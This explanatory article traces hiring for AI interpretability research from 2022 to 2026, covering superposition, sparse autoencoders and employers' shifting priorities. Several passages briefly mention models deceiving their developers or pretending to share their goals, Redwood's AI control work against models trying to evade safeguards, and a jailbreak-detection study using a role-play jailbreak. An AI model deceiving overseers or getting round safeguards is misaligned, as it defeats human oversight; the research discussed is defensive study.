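# Hiring for AI Interpretability Research, 2022 to 2026

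## What interpretability researchers do and what counts as demand for them

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying what happens inside them. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, and nobody writes out the rules they follow. Engineers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the output is good. The resulting program works, but the engineers cannot read it as they would read ordinary software. Several kinds of employer now pay people to work out what those numbers do. Whether this is a secure line of work depends on what the researchers do and what counts as a job.

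*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical test for whether someone understands a neural network. Knowledge of the network's mechanisms should let them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. In another example, image models have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

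### Weights, activations and features

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number called a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on the total. In many networks, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) first replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The *activations* are the values the neurons compute for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4, so its activation is 2. If it receives 1 and 5, the total is −3, and the ReLU makes the activation 0.

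Anyone with a network's files can read every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But these numbers are hard to interpret because they are unlabeled and a modern system has millions of neurons and trillions of weights, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

Researchers look for *features* in the numbers. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or the plural in a noun. The definition is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic, discusses three working definitions and is written with one of them in mind, that a feature is roughly whatever a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron.

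They also assume that features are directions. The activations of three neurons are three numbers, which define a point in three-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, a researcher runs a three-neuron model on cats in various contexts and averages the activations, which come out at 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The direction from zero to that point is the cat feature. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, relies on the same assumption. A researcher using a probe chooses the concept beforehand and looks for where the network represents it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from reverse engineering, where the researcher starts from the network's parts and asks what each one does.

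### Why one neuron responds to several things

Reverse engineering would be much simpler if each neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons in image networks seem to work this way, but Elhage and colleagues report that this is rare in large language models. The standard example, retold in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, is an image-model neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

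The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a network could store three features, A, B and C, using only two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To store an input, the network adds the arrows of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's arrow, number by number, adds the two products and applies a ReLU.

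| Features present | The two stored numbers | A, B, C before the ReLU | A, B, C after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU removes its negative overlap with the other two. When two features occur together, the model recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference.

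Whether representing all three features in two dimensions reduces error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. A network that gives A and B a dimension each and drops C makes a squared error of 1 when C is present, or 0.05 on average. The triangle makes errors only when features occur together, and its average error is about 0.004. If each feature is instead present in half of all inputs, the average error is 0.5 for dropping C and 0.56 for the triangle, so the triangle is no longer better. (These calculations leave out a constant offset that the networks in the paper also learn.) Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained on artificial data with five features and two dimensions. When features were common, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. Once features were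 rare enough, it represented extra ones at an angle to each other.

Someone who watched only the first of the two stored numbers would see it change for A, B and C, and would call it polysemantic. Overlap is only one possible cause, so polysemantic neurons do not prove that features overlap. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others, the simplest of which needs only two features in two dimensions. If the features' arrows are perpendicular to each other but both lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features even though they do not overlap.

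Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to real networks, and by 2026 the doubt had grown. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons describe a language model as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and researchers adopted it to undo superposition.) In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, went further and argued that neurons in large models mostly have one central meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata on the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now thinks detects V shapes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in Hindustan Times' *AI models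 may not be so opaque after all* that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. The outcome of this debate could affect demand for researchers who specialize in undoing superposition.

### Experiments, engineering and theory

Most interpretability work is experimental. Sharkey and colleagues break reverse engineering into three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what a part does, and test the hypothesis. A researcher might spend a week investigating whether a chatbot detects that it is being tested. They write a few hundred prompts, half of them resembling test questions, record the activations and fit a probe. Even a good probe shows only a correlation, so the researcher then pushes the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the answers change. The week might end with plots, code and a short write-up for colleagues,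 quite possibly reporting that the intervention had no effect. In January 2026, Anthropic's advert for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* described the work as "messy experimental science" and asked for people who like writing up their results, even null ones.

Engineering at scale makes such experiments possible on models of commercial size. The work includes fixing jobs that crash and speeding up slow ones, for example from a day to an hour. Anthropic's list of projects for its research engineers includes Garcon, a tool that gives researchers access to a model's internals from an ordinary coding notebook, and a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of activations (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Shuffling matters because a sparse autoencoder that receives activations in their original order picks up patterns that come from the order alone, but it becomes hard once the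 data outgrow one machine's memory. At Goodfire, engineers modified the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, to save activations as the model ran. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations in one night, or about 80,000 a second if the night lasted ten hours.

Theory produces definitions, theorems and mathematical models. Elhage and colleagues did some theory alongside their experiments, asking how a network should store two features in a single number. It could keep only the first, keep only the second, or store them as opposites, one positive and one negative. They worked out the exact error for each option as a function of how rare the features are and how much the second one matters. This gave a map with sharp borders between the regions where each option has the lowest error. They then trained ten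 small networks for each point on the map and found similar borders. Smaller products are more common. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) is an informal note on interference in a network's weights. They published it because they had come to see this interference as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model and not just its response to one example. In an ordinary week, a theorist may produce a page of derivation or a counterexample showing that last week's definition doesn't work.

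Researchers do not divide neatly among the three kinds of work. According to Anthropic's advert, everyone on its interpretability team writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results, and the post requires familiarity with Python. A mathematician could be very useful there but would still have to program.

### What counts as hiring demand

*Hiring demand* means the paid posts that employers fill or try to fill, so a vacancy that stays open for six months counts. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for an interpretability manager whose duties include making hiring plans, finding candidates and persuading them to accept offers. An employer that pays for this work wants people even in a month when nobody signs. The number of adverts is a poor measure of the number of posts, because one advert may cover several hires and another may stay online after the post is filled.

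Five kinds of employer account for the posts:

- AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind study the models they build and sell.
- Start-ups such as Goodfire make interpretability itself the business, and live on investors' money until customers pay.
- Nonprofit laboratories, among them EleutherAI and FAR AI, do research on grants and donations.
- Universities pay professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, usually for a fixed term in the case of the last two.
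- Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, examine companies' models on the state's behalf.

Fellowships are a borderline case of demand. They pay a stipend for several months of supervised research, usually with no promise of a job afterwards, so it makes sense to count fellowship places separately. Part-time posts are easier to count, since two half-time posts make one full-time equivalent (FTE).

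Funding often comes before hiring, so it is worth watching, but it is not a measure of demand for researchers. A laboratory can spend a grant on computers, and a start-up can raise a large sum and hire nobody for a year. Applications measure the supply of people who want the work. If the number of applicants for ten posts rises from one thousand to two thousand the next year, demand has not changed, and each applicant's chances have halved.

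Paper counts can overstate or understate how many people are employed in interpretability research. Students and unpaid enthusiasts write some of the papers, while an engineer who keeps an activation pipeline running may appear on few. Listed affiliations can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues list one co-author under Anthropic but note that he did the work before he joined.

The field's need for a kind of researcher becomes demand only when an employer opens a post, and the two are especially easy to confuse in theoretical work. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that it is unclear whether superposition is true or merely useful. They review several mathematical theories of why neural networks generalise and find that none has yet given interpretability researchers objects they can easily use. This is a strong case that the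 field could use more theorists, but the same passage concedes that progress is possible without foundations, since even confused concepts can be useful in practice. An employer persuaded by that concession would hire another experimenter instead.

Demand can be volatile in two ways, which call for different evidence. The first is a change in the number of posts. For example, if a nonprofit laboratory with ten interpretability researchers lost its main donor, it might employ only five the following year. Those five would do the same work with the same methods, and the five who left could offer another employer the same skills.

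The number of posts can also stay the same while the skills change. Imagine another company with ten interpretability posts, six of them held in the first year by researchers who train sparse autoencoders. The company then decides that simpler tools are good enough, and as people leave, it replaces them with researchers who build probes and test models for misbehaviour. A count in the second year would still show ten posts. Someone who had spent those two years becoming expert in sparse autoencoders would find the company still hiring but would not get an interview.

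## 2022 to 2024: from a few small teams to engineering at scale

In 2022 only a handful of organisations paid people to study the insides of neural networks. Anthropic had a team under Chris Olah, who had worked on the same questions at OpenAI. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had studied when in training its chess program AlphaZero learned concepts such as whether a player can take the queen. OpenAI still did some interpretability research, and in 2023 it released a method in which one language model writes explanations of another's neurons. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Conjecture, a start-up in London, were smaller and had put a large part of their effort into the field. University groups also did some of the work, occasionally with companies. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, for example, was a core contributor to Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models.

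Author lists give a rough idea of how small the effort at Anthropic was. The toy models paper by Elhage and others has 16 authors, but one is the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only five are marked as core research contributors. About half a dozen people probably did most of the work, with help from colleagues who had other jobs.

The experiments needed little equipment. In one set, each network was trained to compress a list of 20 made-up features into five numbers and then rebuild the list. A feature was either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, and the researchers varied how often it was zero. Each feature mattered 0.7 times as much as the one before, so an error on the tenth counted about 4% as much as an error on the first. As in the smaller networks with five features, overlap appeared only once the features were rare. It began with the less important ones, often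 as pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. The pattern was much the same with 80 features compressed into 20 numbers. The team published the code as an online notebook, so anyone with a browser could rerun some of the experiments.

If language models overlap their features in this way, researchers have to separate the features to read them. Elhage and colleagues had suggested building models that don't overlap features, pulling the features apart after training, or combining the two. Anthropic spent much of the following year trying these approaches. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why they gave up on the first, with an argument short enough to check by hand.

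Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next word. The loss used to train language models is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty when A is present, but otherwise it must split its probability among three words. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So a neuron that responds to two unrelated features gives better predictions than one that responds to a single feature, even though the features never occur together. Bricken and colleagues found the same in practice. They trained models so sparse that only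 one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

The remaining option was to separate the features after training. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and Anthropic chose sparse autoencoders to address it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder reads a list of activations from the model under study and tries to output the same list. Copying it would be easy, so the researcher makes the autoencoder pass through an intermediate step in which it describes the activations using as few features as possible. It does this in four stages:

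1. The encoder multiplies the activations by a set of weights, with one row of weights for each feature in the dictionary. It adds a bias (a constant) to each total and applies a ReLU.
2. The result is a code with one number per feature. After the ReLU, nearly all the numbers are zero in a well-trained autoencoder.
3. The decoder has one arrow for each feature. It multiplies each arrow by the feature's number in the code, adds the results and adds a second bias.
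4. The loss compares the output with the original activations and adds a penalty for using many features. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce it.

In symbols, if x is the original list of activations, x̂ the rebuilt one, fᵢ the number for feature i and dᵢ its arrow, the loss for one input is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

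In the triangle example, three features are stored in two numbers, with arrows (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. Suppose A is present at strength 2, so the activations are 2 and 0. Suppose also that training has found these arrows, the encoder uses them as its weights with a bias of −0.05, the decoder's bias is zero and λ is 0.1.

The encoder's three totals are 2, −1 and −1. The bias lowers them to 1.95, −1.05 and −1.05, and the ReLU leaves 1.95, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies A's arrow by 1.95 and outputs 1.95 and 0, which is nearly right. The table compares this code with three others that the autoencoder could have used.

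| Code for A, B, C | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | 1.95, 0 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The codes in the top two rows rebuild the activations perfectly, because the three arrows add up to zero and an extra unit of each changes nothing. Only the penalty favours the code that uses A alone, which is the true description. The penalty also makes the autoencoder learn to understate every feature slightly, because a code of 1.95 has a lower total loss than a code of 2. With λ at 4 or more, the best code for this input would be all zeros, and the autoencoder would miss the feature.

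The penalty includes the length of each arrow because an autoencoder could otherwise halve every number in the code, double the length of every arrow and rebuild exactly the same activations with half the penalty.

The autoencoder starts with arbitrary weights, and the features' meanings and directions aren't specified in advance. A researcher works out afterwards what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. During training, some features stop activating on any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for these dead features and reset their encoder weights to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

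"Towards Monosemanticity" used an autoencoder instead of stronger methods that search for the best code separately for each input, partly because an autoencoder can handle very large datasets and partly because it is weaker. A stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot read, whereas an autoencoder has roughly the same structure as a layer of the model.

Others developed the same tool independently. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge earlier interim reports by outside researchers, which led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Hoagy Cunningham, the second author, also co-wrote Anthropic's large sparse autoencoder paper of May 2024, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation. This suggests that a few months of experiments on small models could lead to a job.

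### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, the team studied a transformer (the kind of network behind modern chatbots) with one layer and 512 neurons. They called it, in some sense, the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and collected its activations for 8 billion of them. They then trained autoencoders on those activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis covers a single dictionary of 4,096 features.

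One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% where the activation is strong. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed it at its highest value, the model produced Arabic after a list of numbers. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages that included only a little Arabic. The team also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, and its autoencoder had an Arabic feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original.

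They had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to test, so they also looked at typical ones. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each at several levels of activation, since many neurons seem easy to interpret from only the texts that activate them most. A score above 8 meant he found the feature quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. This was a small sample with a single judge, but features also did better in automated tests with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude was right 74% of the time when it used an explanation of a feature to pick out the words the feature makes more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

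The share of the model that the features explain is harder to measure. Replacing the activations of the layer of neurons with the autoencoder's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions only 21% as much as removing the layer altogether, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise considerable scepticism about these figures, because each further percentage point probably takes more features than the last. They also found no single measure of an autoencoder's quality, and relied on several measurements and their own reading of the features.

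Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people use, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, chosen partly because they expected to find abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens.

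| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

So making the dictionary eight times larger, from 4 million features to 34 million, gave only about four times as many working features.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. A more useful example is a feature for errors in computer code. It responds to a misspelled variable name, a division by zero or an invalid input in more than one programming language, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, the model reported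 an error that didn't exist. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model gave the answer the code would have produced without the bug.

The paper also reports that Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the training data. The dictionary had 12 million working features, and it was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared more than about once per 12 million tokens. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

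That would take an enormous amount of computation, because the amount needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. If the data have to grow in step with the features, as the researchers think they might, then going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 80 times as many features and 80 times as much data, or over 6,000 times the computation. This estimate excludes dead features, which also take computation. The researchers also could not reliably measure how often a feature fails to respond when its concept is present. They had mostly checked the reverse, that the concept is present when the feature responds.

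Both papers are now partly out of date. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and made them a lower priority. The comparison with neurons also looks weaker, since Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that ordinary neurons can describe a language model just as sparsely. But in the summer of 2024, sparse autoencoders were still the main reason to hire.

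### What scaling did to hiring

In June 2024, three weeks after the Sonnet paper, Anthropic published *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a post openly meant to recruit engineers. According to the post, the interpretability team had 18 people and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. Those seven hires would have brought the team to 25, an increase of almost 40%. Anthropic acknowledged that the need for engineers might surprise readers of the early papers, including the one on toy models, because that work had needed relatively little engineering.

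The main example is shuffling activations. The team's first dataset fitted on one GPU, so shuffling it was trivial. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 100 billion activations of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. The team had been splitting the job among many machines, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled version. If each machine could hold 100 gigabytes, the job would need 1,000 machines, which together would read 100,000 terabytes to shuffle 100. This took hours at first, and later days.

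In the replacement, each machine reads a small part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 numbered files. The files numbered one from all the machines make up the first hundredth of the final order, but they still need to be shuffled together. With 100 terabytes of data, that hundredth is one terabyte, which is too big for one machine, so the engineers split it again the same way. The pieces are then 10 gigabytes each, small enough for one machine to shuffle in memory. The whole process reads the data three times, or 300 terabytes in all, which is less than 1/300 of the previous amount.

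None of this was new to computer science. Anthropic says so, and took the basic idea from a trading firm's blog. The post's other example is similar. To label a feature, a researcher needs to see the texts that activate it most, along with a random selection of texts that activate it less. For millions of features and 100 million tokens, this means dividing both the features and the text among many machines, combining the results, and then fetching the surrounding words, which are scattered across the dataset. This takes an experienced engineer rather than someone who knows a lot about neural networks.

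The team wanted generalists who could move between building pipelines, running experiments and making better use of graphics chips. Because many research ideas fail, it waited for some sign that an idea worked before building infrastructure for it. The success of early sparse autoencoders therefore gave Anthropic more reason to hire engineers, and the engineering side grew as a result.

An undated Anthropic advert for a *Team Manager, Interpretability* also fits this account. It cites the October 2023 paper and says that work on larger models is under way, so Anthropic probably wrote it between then and May 2024. By that time the team had split into three subteams. The company thought that leading research, engineering, projects and people in a larger team was too much for one person, so it paired each technical lead with a manager. The salary was $320,000 to $485,000 plus shares. The duties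 included running recruitment through "a period of significant expansion", which a team of half a dozen wouldn't usually need a manager to do.

The author lists also changed quickly. The May 2024 paper lists 26 authors, 14 of whom were not among the 24 on the October 2023 paper. This count probably overstates hiring, because some of the 14 were likely existing staff from other teams. Still, it suggests that someone joining in 2024 would have found many colleagues who were also new to the work.

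Google DeepMind also needed these skills. In the spring of 2024, its mechanistic interpretability team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team modelled its progress report on Anthropic's monthly updates and spent part of its time testing Anthropic's suggestions. One suggestion, a new way of reviving dead features, worked less well than the old method of resetting them, but the team improved it until the two were about equal. The team adopted only one of the tips from Anthropic's February update. Like Anthropic, it had to write tools for saving and changing a model's activations. A researcher who was good at training autoencoders in early 2024 could have moved from one company to the other without learning much that was new.

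### Redwood Research and Conjecture change direction

Two of the 2022 employers were already moving away from interpretability while Anthropic was hiring. One of them, Redwood Research, had done some of the most careful work in the field. Its researchers traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". They found a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, that accounts for much of the model's performance on this task.

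Redwood also developed a method called causal scrubbing to test such explanations. If an explanation implies that some activation doesn't matter, the researcher replaces it with the activation from a different input and checks whether the model still performs. Redwood tried this on a two-layer model continuing a repeated pattern. The researchers had to refine their explanation four times before it preserved 86% of the performance, and they did not expect to reach explanations that a person could fully understand.

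By 2023 Redwood's priorities had changed, and it later became better known for AI control, designing safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get round them. The critic Charbel-Raphaël wrote in August 2023 that he suspected Redwood had stopped doing interpretability because other methods usually do the same job better. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, made a similar point in reply. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability was very far from the ambitious success it would need, because the results so far were extremely bad and researchers picked the cases they could explain. Replacing part of a model with a human explanation typically made it perform worse than a far smaller model would.

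Greenblatt's example was a study of neurons that detect curves in images, which recovered about half of the performance. He thought this was probably well under 10% of what there was to explain, since early gains in a model's performance take little computation and later ones take far more. The same reasoning applies to the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their one-layer model, and they made a similar point. Greenblatt was speaking for himself, not for Redwood. He was more hopeful about "top-down" interpretability, which starts from a behaviour of the whole model and doesn't need a complete explanation to be useful.

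Some of Conjecture's researchers, including Lee Sharkey, published an early report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, and Bricken and colleagues cite it as similar to their own approach. In February 2023 the company announced that its main research direction would be cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems out of parts whose reasoning people can follow and whose abilities have known limits. This shares an aim with interpretability, but it involves designing new models instead of studying existing ones.

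Both organisations were small, and Anthropic alone was planning to add seven people in the middle of 2024, so these changes may not reflect the wider market. That was little comfort to people who were in the wrong job. The autoencoder work continued after Conjecture changed direction, and Sharkey went on to co-write the paper with Huben and Cunningham. Other employers took up the method, and some of the people who knew how to use it found jobs elsewhere.

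### The 2023 objection that interpretability had no route to safety

Employers who paid for interpretability as safety research needed a reason to think it would make AI safer. Charbel-Raphaël made the most thorough case against that idea in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on 17 August 2023. He had given a talk on interpretability where someone asked what the point of it was, and he realised he didn't have a good answer.

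He mainly criticized the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. He thought this hope rested on a misunderstanding of what makes a model dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could be in a model that is planning violence or in one that is good at spotting guns at airports, and looking at the feature won't show which. The abilities that matter, such as hacking into computers or recognizing a test, belong to the whole system. Removing the knowledge behind them, such as the date or what the user needs, would make the model less useful.

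He also argued that the field was nowhere near detecting deception, which many researchers gave as their reason for doing the work. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had listed eight levels of progress in interpretability, of which only the last two would help against a model trying to deceive its makers. Charbel-Raphaël thought the field had reached level two. If he was right, a company would probably discover a deceptive model by asking it ordinary questions. He wrote that even Redwood's explanation of the Mary and John sentence would take a three-hour video to understand, and it covered a single word. It explained why the model predicted Mary rather than John, but not why it predicted a name at all.

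In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, objected to the post's whole way of arguing. He said that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn. Charbel-Raphaël answered that the same could be said for any research. He has a point, because an employer with ten posts to fill still has to choose between research programmes that might all lead to breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability, and thought they did so because they saw no other direction as promising.

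Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more modest defence. He said he spoke for neither the company nor its interpretability team, whose members disagreed among themselves. He saw the work as a bet on new tools that other safety techniques could build on. Hubinger also replied, and thought Charbel-Raphaël had used his list selectively. He thought it was extremely hard to detect deception by looking inside a model, but that the other methods were harder still.

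Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave a longer defence in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a transcript of a debate the following month. He agreed with most of the criticism. He thought that most published interpretability was very bad and of basically no practical use, but that this was normal for a new science, as it had been for quantum mechanics in its early days. He thought researchers were looking at the wrong units, like someone who records the transistors in a laptop and asks which one is the web browser.

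His reason for optimism was mathematical. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with that many parameters, fitted to text from the internet, would act much like a lookup table, reproducing its training data and failing on anything new. Because GPT-3 can handle sentences it has never seen, Bushnaq inferred that the algorithm inside it must have a much shorter description than the list of its weights, and that the job of interpretability is to find it. He supported this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Many different settings of a network's weights give exactly the same behaviour, so the network has fewer effective parameters than its number of weights suggests.

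Charbel-Raphaël doubted that the short description would always exist. Strong chess players memorise some endgames, and a chess program might do the same, with no simpler rule behind its moves. Bushnaq accepted that parts of a model are probably just stored facts, but said that these are easy to understand because a person can treat them as a database. He thought the hard part was how the model knows when to look something up. Neither could settle the matter with an example. Bushnaq named only one piece of reverse engineering that he believed was probably right, the small network that adds numbers with Fourier transforms, and Charbel-Raphaël could reply that arithmetic is much easier to describe exactly than language. Bushnaq's argument is attractive to theorists because it implies that the field needs new mathematics before it can do its job. But he argued only that a short description exists,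 which gives an employer no idea how long it would take to find.

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out a few weeks after this debate, and Charbel-Raphaël added a comment to the transcript saying it had changed his mind a little. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still thought large problems remained. He stood by his view of the community's priorities and thought more of the money should go to governance. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply on the forum LessWrong, describes three of his general reasons for doubt as valid and offers an answer to each.

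His central demand, that researchers show what interpretability does for safety that cheaper methods can't, has since become a common standard in the field, and researchers who take the pragmatic approach choose their projects by it. Others have objected to this. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the case for turning away from ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model more or less completely. One complaint in that discussion is that interpretability is expensive and has to compete with methods that never look inside the model. The projects that survive are then the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

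## 2025: Google DeepMind stops prioritising sparse autoencoders

On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was making research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had been its main focus the year before. The team had tested them on a practical task that simpler methods could also do, roughly as Charbel-Raphaël had asked of the field in 2023, and a linear probe did better. It published the results as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a set of short reports that it didn't think would make a good paper.

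Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against. The features autoencoders found were clearly not random, but when someone typed an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, the active ones didn't always match a clear explanation.

The team saw two ways to justify the work. The first was the hope that autoencoders would find the concepts a model really uses, but the researchers thought current autoencoders were far from this and weren't sure that such a set of concepts exists. The second was that an imperfect tool could still be useful, for example for detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. They reasoned that a tool that will eventually help with such a hard problem should already help with something that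 is difficult without it. So they looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and on which they expected autoencoders to have an advantage.

### A test on harmful requests

The task was to detect whether a user wants a chatbot to help with something harmful. This is difficult because people add text called jailbreaks to their requests to get a model to answer when it would normally refuse. New jailbreaks appear all the time, so a detector has to work on ones that weren't in its training data, which researchers call generalising out of distribution.

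The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, including one that tells the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show. It also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contains. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from training and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for checking the detectors on similar data and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

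All the detectors worked on activations from one layer of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The linear probe used every activation in the layer, several thousand numbers, while the autoencoder probes used only a few features. To build a probe with 20 features, for example, the team could pick the 20 whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts, and fit a classifier to those alone.

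The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data and the autoencoder probes to do better on new data. Suppose the training set contains many questions, all of them harmless. A probe that can use thousands of numbers may learn that a question mark means a prompt is safe, and then fail on a harmful question. A probe that can use only a feature for danger and a feature for violence can't make that mistake.

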